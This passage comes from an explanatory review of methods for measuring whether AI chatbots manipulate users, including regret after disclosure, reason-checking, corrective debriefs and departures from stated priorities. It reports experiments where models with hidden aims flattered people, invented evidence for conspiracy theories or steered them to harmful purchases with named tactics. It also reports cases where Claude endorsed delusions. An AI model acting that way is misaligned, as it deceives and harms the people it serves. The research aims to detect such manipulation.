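Smith and colleagues coded all 1,927 messages from the DISARM users. In about 40% of them, people carried on without resistance. In 28% they disputed the content of the advice, for instance by asking for citations or explaining why it didn't suit their circumstances, and in 24% they tried to steer the model, for example by asking about other options. In fewer than 5% they confronted the model about its motives, as when one person wrote, "I need objective advice, not flattery".

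The 40% figure probably overstates how passive people were once they knew. Participants sent about eight messages each, two or three of them before the first notice. Counting only the later messages would better measure how people respond to disclosure.

People who resisted less moved further towards the model's aim, but the correlation was modest (0.28), and people who already found the advice convincing had less reason to argue. Confronting the model about its motives was not reliably associated with the direction in which people's beliefs moved. An evaluator who used angry accusations as the measure of regret would therefore miss most of the people who quietly discounted the advice.

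### Regret in ordinary use

Outside the laboratory, users aren't debriefed, but they sometimes come to regret following a chatbot's advice and tell it so. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models classified the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones.

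The researchers studied what they call disempowerment, which is broader than manipulation and covers false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really the user's own, and actions that don't fit the user's values. Nobody had given Claude a hidden aim, and in many cases the user had asked it for a verdict or a script. The study is therefore better evidence about when people express regret than about how often AI systems manipulate them.

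In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some messages had led to arguments or to the recipient blocking the sender.

Another group of about 50 had come to believe elaborate falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them. They appeared to have acted on these beliefs by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements, and some had suffered serious losses. Yet most still held their beliefs and expressed no regret.

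People expressed regret more often over inauthentic actions than over false beliefs, but at least part of this difference comes from how the researchers found the cases. They treated expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against their own values, so regret was bound to be common among those cases. One of the signs of a false belief was that the person acted on it, which requires no regret.

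Even so, the second group exposes a serious weakness in the indicator, because people can only regret an influence they recognise. Someone who still believes the conspiracy theory does not see that they were misled. In an experiment, the debrief gives them a chance to find out. Ordinary use has no debrief, so the people a chatbot has misled most thoroughly may be the least likely to complain.

#### Why logs undercount regret

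Signs of a harmful action appeared in 0.018% of the conversations and signs of a harmful false belief in 0.048%, which would be about 270 and 720 out of 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds. They examined each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user realised something had gone wrong, returned to the same conversation and said so.

Conversation logs can miss most of the messages that people would regret if they understood how they came to write them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people each send such a message. Half of them realise how they came to write it, a fifth of those return to the conversation, and half of those mention their regret. The logs would then record regret from only 50 of the 1,000 people, or 5%.

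The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. A user can regret sending a text message within minutes, while the chat is still open, but may take years to regret leaving a partner or a job, and by then may not connect the decision with a chatbot. The study found no cases in which users had adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own, but the researchers warn against taking this as evidence that there were none.

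Users' immediate approval can't make up for the missing evidence. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of consenting users, some weeks after they sought advice on a major decision, whether they would still decide the same way.

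### Beliefs that survive a debrief

A debrief can fail to remove an influence even when people fully accept what they are told. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They told some students that they had done extremely well and others that they had done badly. The researchers then revealed that the scores were invented. When the students estimated how well they had really done, those given high scores still gave higher estimates than those given low ones.

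Psychologists call this belief perseverance. One common explanation is that people think of reasons for a belief while they hold it, and keep those reasons after its original basis is gone. A student with a high score may have remembered that she is good at reading people, which seems just as true after the debrief.

The same thing could easily happen after a conversation with an AI model. If a chatbot persuades someone that overwork pays off, she may think of two successful friends who work all weekend. The debrief discredits the chatbot but not her friends' example, so she may keep the belief and sincerely say she has good reasons for it. Her regret score would then be low even though the manipulation succeeded. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard found that perseverance largely disappeared when they explained it to the students, so a debrief for an AI experiment could explain it too.

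Correcting the false claims one by one can also have a large effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and had them talk to another copy of the model, which rebutted the first copy's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

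One participant in a second experiment had wondered whether the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence that it does rose from 49% to 99% during the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

This looks like strong regret, but the regret formula can't be applied because only people in the misled group rated their belief again after the debrief. The debrief revealed the deception but also made a new case against the theory, and people can be persuaded by that case without minding how the first conversation worked.

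A final belief below the starting level does not show that the first conversation had no lasting effect. When the model argued against the theory from the start, belief fell by 12.1 points. People who heard the case for the theory and then a case against it ended only 5.8 points below where they started. The second experiment, which used an ordinary version of GPT-4o, had a similar gap, with falls of 12.9 and 3.2 points. Some of the misleading conversation's influence may have remained, or the corrective conversation may have been less persuasive than a full argument against the theory. To find out, researchers could give the same corrective conversation to people who had never heard the false claims and compare the two groups' final beliefs.

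### Standing by a choice, and regretting it for other reasons

People can hold on to a choice by rationalising it, much as they hold on to a belief through perseverance. Before the debrief, shoppers in the eBook experiment had each picked a book, rated how well it suited them, said how likely they were to read it, and decided whether to keep it. Giving the book up after the debrief meant going back on all of this, so some shoppers who kept theirs may have been defending their earlier answers.

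Researchers could remove one source of this pressure by debriefing a randomly chosen half of the participants before the first dollar offer. Comparing the share of keepers in the two halves would show how the disclosure affects people who have not yet made that decision.

Even so, it can be hard to tell whether someone is rationalising. A shopper may decide that she likes the look of the thriller, whoever paid for it, and enjoy reading it. It helps to ask separately about the choice and how she came to make it. A third kind of question concerns the manipulator's aim. Shen and colleagues revealed the hidden incentive to participants, then asked whether it was morally wrong. Someone could strongly agree that it was and still hold the belief that the model had encouraged.

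Regret can also come from bad luck. Suppose an honest adviser explains the risks of a fund, an investor understands them and buys it, and the market crashes. She may regret listening, though nobody manipulated her. An investor who made money on a manipulative tip may have no regrets. The messages in the Claude conversations raise the same problem, because "I regretted it instantly" might mean that the words weren't really the sender's own, or only that the reply was unkind. "It wasn't me" is better evidence, since it is a complaint about how the message came about.

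Experiments can avoid most of this by asking people before they know how their choices turned out. The eBook shoppers made both decisions before they could read their books, so disappointment with the story can't explain the drop. When a study follows people for longer, random assignment should spread good and bad luck evenly across the groups, if the advice was equally good. If the manipulative adviser also recommended worse investments, its targets would have more losses to regret, and researchers would need to compare people with similar results.

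Finally, a participant may take the dollar because she is annoyed with the researchers for fooling her and wants nothing more to do with their book. A comparison group controls for this annoyance only if its members learn of a comparable deception. Search users in the eBook experiment were also deceived, about sponsored placement, but that deception was milder than having a chatbot argue for the sponsor while posing as a neutral guide.

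The annoyance may also have been unusually weak in that study because Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in research involving deception. Customers of a real shop might react much more strongly to the same disclosure, because they never agreed to be deceived and the shop would have deceived them for profit.

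## Belief change that the target cannot support with reasons

Someone who stands by a new belief after a debrief may have good reasons for it or may be defending it with whatever comes to mind. Researchers can try to tell which by examining the person's reasons, which is also the test that Noggle's account of manipulation suggests.

A person can have a good reason for a belief without holding the belief because of that reason. Suppose a chatbot flatters a saver into buying a fund, and she later notices that its fees are low. She can now defend the purchase, but she bought the fund because of the flattery. Asking people for reasons mostly shows whether they have any. To find out whether reasons changed their minds, researchers have to add or remove the reasons and see whether the belief changes.

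### Asking why and checking the answer

The simplest method is to ask people what changed their minds, as Shen and colleagues did with open-ended questions after the second belief rating. A coder can then check whether each reason appeared in the conversation, whether it is true and whether it bears on the claim. Here are some invented answers from people who had come to agree that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial:

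| Stated reason | In the conversation? | True? | Bears on the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shares have usually beaten savings accounts over several decades" | Yes | Yes | Partly: it supports investing, but not taking high risks |
| "The fund it told me about has never had a losing year" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "It understood how hard I work" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "My sister doubled her money last year" | No | Perhaps | Barely: it is a single case |

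The third answer is the clearest sign of belief change without reasons. The fourth is ambiguous because the target may have thought of her sister either during the conversation or only when the researchers asked.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) coded answers like these on a large scale. In its first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory talked with a model, which in most versions argued against the theory with evidence. People whose belief fell then wrote a sentence or two about what they had found persuasive. They overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But the coding recorded only the kind of reason people gave, not whether the facts they cited were true. The question also presupposed that the AI's comments had persuaded them.

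*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) let people attribute a change of mind to their peers' reasons, their peers' ratings, their own further thought, or new information from outside the experiment. People whose peers included a bot chose "new information" more often than people without one, although the bot was the only difference between the groups at that stage. The paper suggests that they may have meant the facts and sources the bot had cited. If so, a researcher who took the answers literally would have wrongly attributed the bot's influence to outside sources, such as the news or friends.

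### Giving people the facts without the persuader

A second method is to have some randomly chosen people read the facts from a conversation without talking to the AI. Akbulut and colleagues used similar information cards, but the cards didn't reproduce what the model told people. For a closer match, researchers could extract the factual claims from each transcript and give them to a new participant as a plain list. Costello, Pennycook and Rand have used a model to extract claims for analysis and found about 26 per conversation in their standard version.

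The share of the belief shift that the facts alone leave unexplained is then:

unexplained share = (hidden-aim shift − facts-only shift) / (hidden-aim shift − neutral shift)

In the earlier invented example, beliefs shift by 14 points with a hidden aim and by 3 in the neutral arm. If people who only read the facts shift by 9 points, the unexplained share is (14 − 9) / (14 − 3), or about 45%.

This calculation assumes that readers absorb the facts as well as people in a conversation do, and that a fact has the same effect in both settings. If readers skimmed the list and the facts had only three quarters of their full effect, the 6 points they gained over the neutral arm would have been 8 had they read it fully, and the unexplained share would be 3/11, or 27%. The 5-point difference is also subject to sampling error. With 400 people in each arm and a standard deviation of 22 points, its 95%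 interval runs from about 2 to 8 points, so the share could be anywhere from 18% to 73% even if the 11 points in the denominator were known exactly.

The unexplained share also differs from the share due to manipulation, because people in a conversation can ask about whatever confuses them, and a clear answer helps them reason. An honest-persuasion arm that uses the same facts can separate this benefit from the rest. If beliefs in that arm shift by 12 points, honest conversation accounts for 3 of the 5 unexplained points. That leaves 2 points, or 18% of the hidden-aim effect, that honest persuasion didn't produce.

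Experiments have come close to this design. In their second experiment, with 903 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single tailored message by 11.8 and a chat about something unrelated by 1.4. They estimate that the message retained 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. But the AI wrote the message as an argument, so the message's effect includes rhetoric as well as facts.

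*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages. The study didn't match the facts in the messages to those in the conversations, which can hold many more. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the density of factual claims may account for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders. The same factor could explain part of the advantage of conversations over messages.

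Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, presented the same five facts about recycling or public transit in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Of chatbot users, 79% said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of essay readers, but 29% of both groups reported a stronger intention to act. Each of those groups had only 14 people, and the essay was itself meant to persuade, so the experiment is more useful as a model for a larger study than as evidence.

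#### Keeping the persuader and removing the facts

In one version of their first experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the model to persuade people out of a conspiracy theory without evidence or reasoned argument. It said that the theory was false, then used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. Belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version.

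That 3.8-point fall is the closest these experiments come to belief change without reasons. Some of it may be the ordinary drift seen after unrelated chats, and some people may have trusted the AI's bare statement that the theory was false, which is a kind of reason. The instruction removed facts and arguments together, so we can't tell from this result which mattered more.

In another version, which comes close to an honest-persuasion arm, the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and the AI still used evidence. Belief fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than in the standard version. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so knowing the AI's aim may have weakened the effect somewhat.

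### Taking the reasons away

A third method is to tell people which of the model's claims were false and then ask them to rate their belief again. If those claims changed someone's mind, withdrawing them should reverse the change. If the rating returns to its starting level, the belief probably depended on the claims. If it doesn't, the person may have other good reasons for the belief, may have since thought up reasons for it, or may have no reasons at all.

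The best evidence comes from the four experiments by Costello and colleagues, with 3,996 participants in total, in which a model argued for or against conspiracy theories. The researchers allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
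|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Experiment 2: ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Experiment 3: GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Experiment 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Experiment 4: Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Experiment 4: Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as persuasive on average when it promoted the theory as when it debunked it. Debunking produced more of the largest changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model debunked the theory, compared with 7% when it promoted it. The fourth experiment also tested GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points as a result.

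People also rated the misleading AI highly. In the first experiment, they gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI. They also said it gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and they judged the two about equally unbiased. The second experiment had similar results. A pooled analysis of all four experiments reports better ratings for debunking, which conflicts with the paper's abstract, so the finding is most secure for the first two. Researchers therefore need to check the arguments themselves and not rely on targets' ratings of them.

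#### What the reversal implies

After the corrective conversation, people believed the theory less than they had at the start, which suggests that they still responded to reasons after talking to the misleading model. The model had given them false evidence, they had drawn a fairly natural conclusion from it, and they dropped the conclusion when they learned that the evidence was false. "Belief change without reasons" therefore describes their case poorly, although many philosophers would call what happened to them manipulation.

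The correction also included new arguments against the theory, so it may have done more than remove reasons. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against the theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed lower, so the correction didn't simply undo whatever the first model had achieved. This eases the concern only a little, because the corrector's task was to rebut false claims, and most of what it could say about a conspiracy theory would have supported the debunking.

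A cleaner test would randomly assign people to one of two corrections. One group would learn only that particular claims were invented, and the other would also hear the evidence against the theory. The first group's ratings would show how much of the belief had depended on the invented claims.

### Comparing the change with balanced deliberation

The fourth method compares people's changes of mind with those that follow a fair discussion. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts before the organisers survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s.

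For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took 65 policy proposals, including a wealth tax and ranked-choice voting, from four American deliberative polls. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models about either one of the policy topics or travel. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the policy conversations. There was no such association after the travel conversations, so merely thinking about the proposals while filling in the survey doesn't explain the result.

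The AI conversations didn't reproduce every effect of deliberation, however. The standard deviation of opinions, on a 0–10 scale, fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, though that rise wasn't significantly different from the change in the travel group. Deliberation also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more likely than fellow citizens to tell people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

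None of the models was instructed to persuade anyone, so the study can't show whether the comparison would expose a manipulative model. A model could also pass by moving people in the right direction for bad reasons. If support for solar power rose in a deliberative poll, a solar company's chatbot could closely match that result by frightening people into the same view. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar results don't show similar mechanisms.

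A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation. The model may have used relevant information that the briefing materials left out, or the facts may have changed since the poll, which is why the researchers excluded immigration. They recommend investigating large differences one by one. Because the method compares group averages, it can't show whether any particular person changed their mind for good reasons. It is best suited to finding topics on which a model's influence looks odd.

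### People invent reasons

The first method relies on people knowing why they changed their minds, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe one of their examples, in which passers-by compared items of clothing laid out in a row and chose the one on the far right disproportionately often. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually all of them denied that it had mattered.

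In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly change a person's answer and then ask the person to explain it. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues did this during a Swedish election campaign (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013), using sleight of hand to move people's survey answers to the opposite political side. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and they gave reasons for attitudes they had never reported. Someone who changed her mind after a conversation with an AI could just as easily give a respectable argument that played no part in the change.

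This evidence has limits. In a similar experiment in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that people were less confident about the altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change. Their voting intentions also stayed the same, unlike in Sweden. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-examination of Nisbett and Wilson's study of stockings, argues that sceptics about introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to report.

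The best way to check people's explanations of why they changed their minds is with an experiment. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that people said the AI's facts and arguments had persuaded them, and that removing these reduced the AI's effect on beliefs by about two thirds. The explanations were therefore roughly right as a group, though any one of them could still have been invented.

Researchers could also measure how readily people invent reasons by changing their answer to an unrelated question and coding the explanations they give for the altered answer. If those explanations pass the three checks as often as explanations for real belief changes do, researchers can learn very little from the checks.

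The facts-only comparison and the comparison with deliberation don't have this problem, because they use only ratings. The correction method has it to a lesser degree, because reasons people thought up themselves can produce belief perseverance.

### People forget good reasons

Someone who read a careful review of a medicine's safety a year ago may now remember only that the medicine is safe. She can't give reasons for her belief, but nobody manipulated her.

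Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995), in *The Responsive Voter*, showed how common this could be. They gave 356 adults on Long Island a fact sheet about two invented candidates for Congress, then reached 211 of them by telephone between 1 and 31 days later. People had forgotten most of the information, but their overall opinions of the candidates still reflected it. The researchers proposed that people keep a running tally, updating their opinion as they learn each fact and then forgetting the fact. This is called on-line processing, in contrast to memory-based judgement, in which people form an opinion from whatever they can remember when asked.

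Other studies have found similar results. In a 1964 experiment that Lodge and colleagues cite, William Watts and William McGuire followed people for six weeks and found that remembering a message's arguments had no systematic effect on whether the opinion change lasted. In *When does the forgetting of trait-implying behaviors affect subsequent person impressions?*, people told to forget someone's behaviour recalled less of it, but the traits they had inferred still influenced what they later learned about that person.

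People don't always judge this way. In *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, about half the participants relied only on the items in front of them, and the rest also used items they recalled. Much of this research also concerns opinions about people, and factual beliefs may depend more on remembered evidence.

Forgetting mainly affects the first method, and researchers can limit it by asking for reasons straight after the conversation, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand did. In a follow-up, they could show people a list of claims and ask which ones had influenced them, since recognising a reason is easier than recalling it. Answers to an open question weeks later can mislead. Lodge and colleagues think that people who have forgotten their reasons search for plausible ones that fit the opinion they still hold.

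Delaying a correction creates a similar problem, because someone who no longer remembers that an invented statistic persuaded her may not see why its withdrawal should affect her belief. To address this, researchers can remind her what she wrote at the time. The facts-only comparison still works after a delay if everyone gives their second rating after the same interval. Like the comparison with deliberation, it doesn't require anyone to remember their reasons.

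### False and misleading facts count as reasons

Mills raises the most damaging objection, which is that manipulators also give people reasons. If coders recorded only whether people had relevant reasons, a model that invented statistics would be rated less manipulative than one that relied on flattery.

Checking whether the reasons are true solves part of this problem. But a model can mislead people with true statements, for example by listing suspicious facts about an event and leaving out their ordinary explanations. Costello and colleagues found that even the truth-constrained model raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. In the first experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracy theories still raised belief by 10.7 points. Many of the reasons people took from those conversations would pass all three checks.

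The facts-only comparison also fails when the model invents facts. People who only read those facts may shift their beliefs almost as far as people in the conversation. The unexplained share will then be close to zero, which makes a deceptive model look harmless. Researchers can add another reading arm, in which people get the list with the false claims removed and the missing context restored. In the earlier example, readers of the original list shifted by 9 points. If readers of the repaired list shifted by only 5, the falsehoods and omissions would account for 4 of the 11 points.

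Correction works well against invented facts because there is a specific claim to withdraw. If everything the model said was true, the correction has to supply what it left out. Balanced deliberation should also expose the selective use of true facts, at least on topics with a recent poll, because the organisers try to give people the facts on both sides.

All of these remedies require someone to decide which missing facts matter, and that is hard to judge consistently. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the coders agreed less about misleading but true statements than about any other tactic.

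## Decisions against the target's own stated interests

Judging people's reasons is difficult, so researchers can instead use the test that Barnhill's account suggests, which is to measure how far people's choices depart from what they said they wanted before the conversation. Researchers can record what people want as a list of goals or a ranking of priorities. Asking people to divide 100 points among their priorities gives more information, because it shows how much more one priority matters than another.

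### Scoring two choices

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a scenario in which a shopper with an iPhone wants a reliable fitness tracker for at most $150. One tracker costs $140 and has 6,500 reviews, but it works best with Android phones. Another costs $130 and syncs easily with an iPhone, but it has no reviews and is available only as a pre-order on the seller's website.

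Suppose the shopper gives 30 of her 100 points to price, 50 to safety (meaning the chance that she gets a working product and doesn't lose her money) and 20 to convenience. The researchers rate each tracker from 0 to 10 on each priority. These weights and ratings are invented:

| | Price (weight 0.3) | Safety (weight 0.5) | Convenience (weight 0.2) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed tracker | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
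| Pre-order tracker | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4.9 |

The departure is the score of the best available option minus the score of the chosen one. If the shopper picks the pre-order tracker, which scores 4.9, when the best option scores 7.5, her departure is 2.6 points. One shopper's departure is weak evidence of manipulation, since people ignore their own priorities for many reasons. The useful figure is the difference in average departure between the hidden-aim arm and the comparison arms.

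The ratings have to reflect the facts, not what the AI told her. If a chatbot falsely promised a full refund, she might rate the pre-order tracker's safety at 8. The tracker would then score 7.9 by her own reckoning and beat the reviewed one, so choosing it would fit her priorities even though she had been deceived.

Weighted sums don't suit every priority. If the shopper has only $150, no amount of convenience makes up for a price of $200, so researchers should ask about firm limits separately. They should also show people the range of options before asking for weights. Someone might give price 30 points when trackers cost between $120 and $160, but 60 points if some cost $600.

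### An experiment with harmful options

Sabour and colleagues wrote the shopper's needs themselves, rather than using weights like these, and designed one option to be the best. Their 233 participants each worked through three scenarios, which gave 699 cases. The scenarios were financial for 116 people (choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss supplement or an online clothes shop) and emotional for the other 117 (poor self-image, an argument with a close friend or a difficult boss).

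Each scenario offered one best option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options were a product that showed signs of being a scam, one that went over budget, and a cheap one with a costly subscription. In the emotional scenarios, the best option was to tackle the problem constructively, and the harmful ones were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the model, all of which had the participant's scores on a personality test:

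- The neutral agent had instructions to help the person find the most suitable option.
- The hidden-aim agent had instructions to steer the person away from the best option. Its prompt promised 100 points if the person came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the best.
- The strategy agent had the same aim and also a list of eleven manipulation strategies, from which it picked one for each reply.

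The researchers treated a person's highest-rated option as her choice. A shift was harmful if she moved from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. It was favourable if she moved to the best option, or dropped a harmful option that had tied with it. The shifts in the table are percentages of cases, and the last two columns are percentages of people.

| Scenarios and agent | Harmful shift | Favourable shift | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned signs of influence unprompted |
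|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden aim and strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.5% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and strategies | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.8% |

The paper's abstract reports harmful shifts in financial decisions as 62.3% with the hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral agent, but the results text and detailed tables of the latest version give 61.4% and 28.3%. The second pair is better to use because with it the shifts and the unchanged choices add up to 100%.

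#### How much the hidden aim changed

Subtracting the neutral agent's rate leaves a difference of 33.1 percentage points in the financial scenarios (61.4 − 28.3) and 29.5 in the emotional ones (42.3 − 12.8). If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the financial difference would run from about 21 to 45 points. But each person contributed three cases, and someone who trusts the agent once may well trust it again. Even if each person's three results were identical, the interval would run from about 12 to 54 points, which is still well above zero.

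The difference between the two groups reflects the neutral agent's useful advice as well as manipulation. In the financial scenarios, the neutral agent raised the average rating of the best option by 1.0 points, while the hidden-aim agent lowered it by 0.6, so good advice accounts for 1.0 of the 1.6-point gap. The hidden-aim agent's effect is clearer in the ratings of the option it was pushing, which rose by 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 for the neutral agent. A control group that rated the options twice without talking to any AI would separate the two influences better.

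Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible to manipulation in financial decisions, perhaps because they trust an AI's apparent objectivity there. This seems doubtful, because the agent's hidden aim had about the same effect in both kinds of scenario. Harmful shifts were 17 points more common in the financial scenarios overall, but they were 15.5 points more common even with the neutral agent.

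Most people found the manipulative agents helpful, although in the financial scenarios the share who found the strategy agent helpful (78.9%) was significantly lower than the share for the neutral agent (97.5%). The last column counts only the suspicions that people volunteered when describing their overall impressions, because the researchers never asked about ulterior motives.

#### Why the list of strategies added little

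Even the agent without the list had instructions to manipulate people by nudging them subtly, appearing neutral, adapting to their personalities and letting them feel that they had reached the conclusion on their own. The experiment therefore compared two manipulative agents, one free to use any tactic and one given a list of tactics.

The list of tactics may have added little. The strategy agent used one of four tactics in 82% of its replies in the financial scenarios and 84% in the emotional ones. The four were dwelling on how pleasant the option would be, drawing attention away from its drawbacks, presenting the drawbacks as benefits, and charm. A model told to sell a dubious fitness tracker would probably do these things without a list. The paper reports tactics only for the agent with the list, so readers can't check how often the other agent used the same ones.

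The list could also have a moderate effect, since the 95% interval for the difference between the two agents in the financial scenarios runs from about −14 to +11 points, even before allowing for repeated cases from the same person. The experiment does show that an agent with a hidden aim can do a lot of damage without the list.

### Whose idea of the target's interests

A best option chosen by the researchers is the easiest standard to apply, because the right answer is the same for everyone, but that answer can be debatable. In the fitness-tracker scenario, the shopper owns an iPhone and wants accuracy and battery life. A third tracker, at $160, has excellent accuracy, a longer battery life than the supposed best option and seamless syncing with an iPhone. Someone who chose to pay the extra $10 for these features would count as harmed. In the argument with a friend, one of the supposedly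 harmful options is to accept some of the blame and apologise for one's own part, which plenty of sensible people would do.

The target's earlier ranking avoids this problem, but a ranking of priorities is a better baseline than a ranking of products. Someone who learns that a tracker has no reviews can change her mind about the tracker without changing what she wants from one. Good advice changes people's choices too, so counting any change in a person's top-rated option as a departure can hide the effect of manipulation. In the financial cases, favourable and harmful shifts together made up 60% of choices with the neutral agent and 67% with the hidden-aim agent. That 7-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size, so this measure would have hidden most of a 33-point effect.

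A third standard is the target's own later judgement, once she has accurate information about every option and knows how the AI tried to influence her. Withdrawal after disclosure is one form of this. The standard allows for people who changed their minds because they learned something, but by the time they are asked, they may also be defending a choice they have already made. To avoid this problem, researchers can give a separate, randomly chosen group a complete, accurate fact sheet instead of a conversation, then see what people with the same priorities choose. Sabour and colleagues explained the best options to participants at the end but collected ratings only before and after the conversation, so nobody knows how many participants would have agreed that those options were best.

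Most evaluations should probably base the main score on the priorities people stated earlier and use their informed later judgement as a check. Researchers can most safely rely on their own view of the best option when hardly anyone could knowingly want the alternative, such as paying for a product that doesn't exist.

### Departures that aren't manipulation

People can abandon their stated priorities for good reasons. A father shopping for a child's car seat puts price first. An honest adviser shows him crash-test results, and he decides that safety matters more and buys a more expensive seat. His departure score is high even though nobody manipulated him, so this measure needs an honest-persuasion arm, just as belief shift does. Researchers can also let people revise their priorities after the conversation and ask them to explain any changes.

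Some people have no settled preference to depart from. In the financial scenarios, participants first rated the best option less than one point above the one the agents would later push, on a scale from 1 to 10. With preferences that weak, a small nudge or a second look at the options is enough to reverse the order. This may partly explain why more than a quarter of the neutral agent's financial cases ended in a harmful shift. Researchers could ask for the ratings twice before the conversation, some hours apart, to find out how often people reverse their ranking on their own. Asking how confident people are seems less useful, because initial confidence didn't predict whether people's choices would get better or worse in this experiment.

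To protect participants, Sabour and colleagues asked them to imagine themselves in situations that the researchers had written, so nobody stood to lose $130 of their own money or a real friend. The best tenth of participants earned a bonus for the quality of their conversations and for finishing in good time, but not for choosing well. People might guard their own money more carefully than an imaginary shopper's. But they might be easier to influence about a real argument with a friend, when they are upset and want someone to take their side.

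Akbulut and colleagues offered choices backed by small amounts of real money. A compromise would be to keep the written scenarios and pay participants according to how well their choice meets the shopper's needs. The interests would still be artificial, but participants would have a reason to care about them.

### When the AI changes the interest first

Manipulation can also change the priorities themselves. Suppose the chatbot doesn't lie about the pre-order tracker but spends ten minutes telling the shopper how tiresome it is to own an inconvenient gadget, and that only anxious people read reviews. Afterwards she gives 30 points to price, 10 to safety and 60 to convenience. With these weights, the reviewed tracker scores 6.3 and the pre-order one 7.7. She buys the pre-order tracker, and her choice matches the priorities she now states.

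Researchers can catch this if they ask for the weights both before and after the conversation and calculate the departure with each set. By her earlier weights it is 2.6 points, and by her later ones it is zero, so the influence must have worked through her priorities. That alone doesn't make it manipulation, since the father buying the car seat would show the same pattern. The two cases may differ in how long the change lasts. If the researchers ask again a week later and the shopper's old weights have returned while the father's have not, that is some evidence that the chatbot gave her a mood and the adviser gave him a reason. (It isn't conclusive, because people forget good reasons and can get used to bad ones.)

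Comparing a person's decisions with their stated interests requires a record of those interests from before the influence began. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year may sincerely say that time with it matters more to her than seeing friends. If a researcher first records her interests then, her decision to stay home with the chatbot will match them, even if the chatbot's influence produced that preference.

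### Manipulation that serves the target's interests

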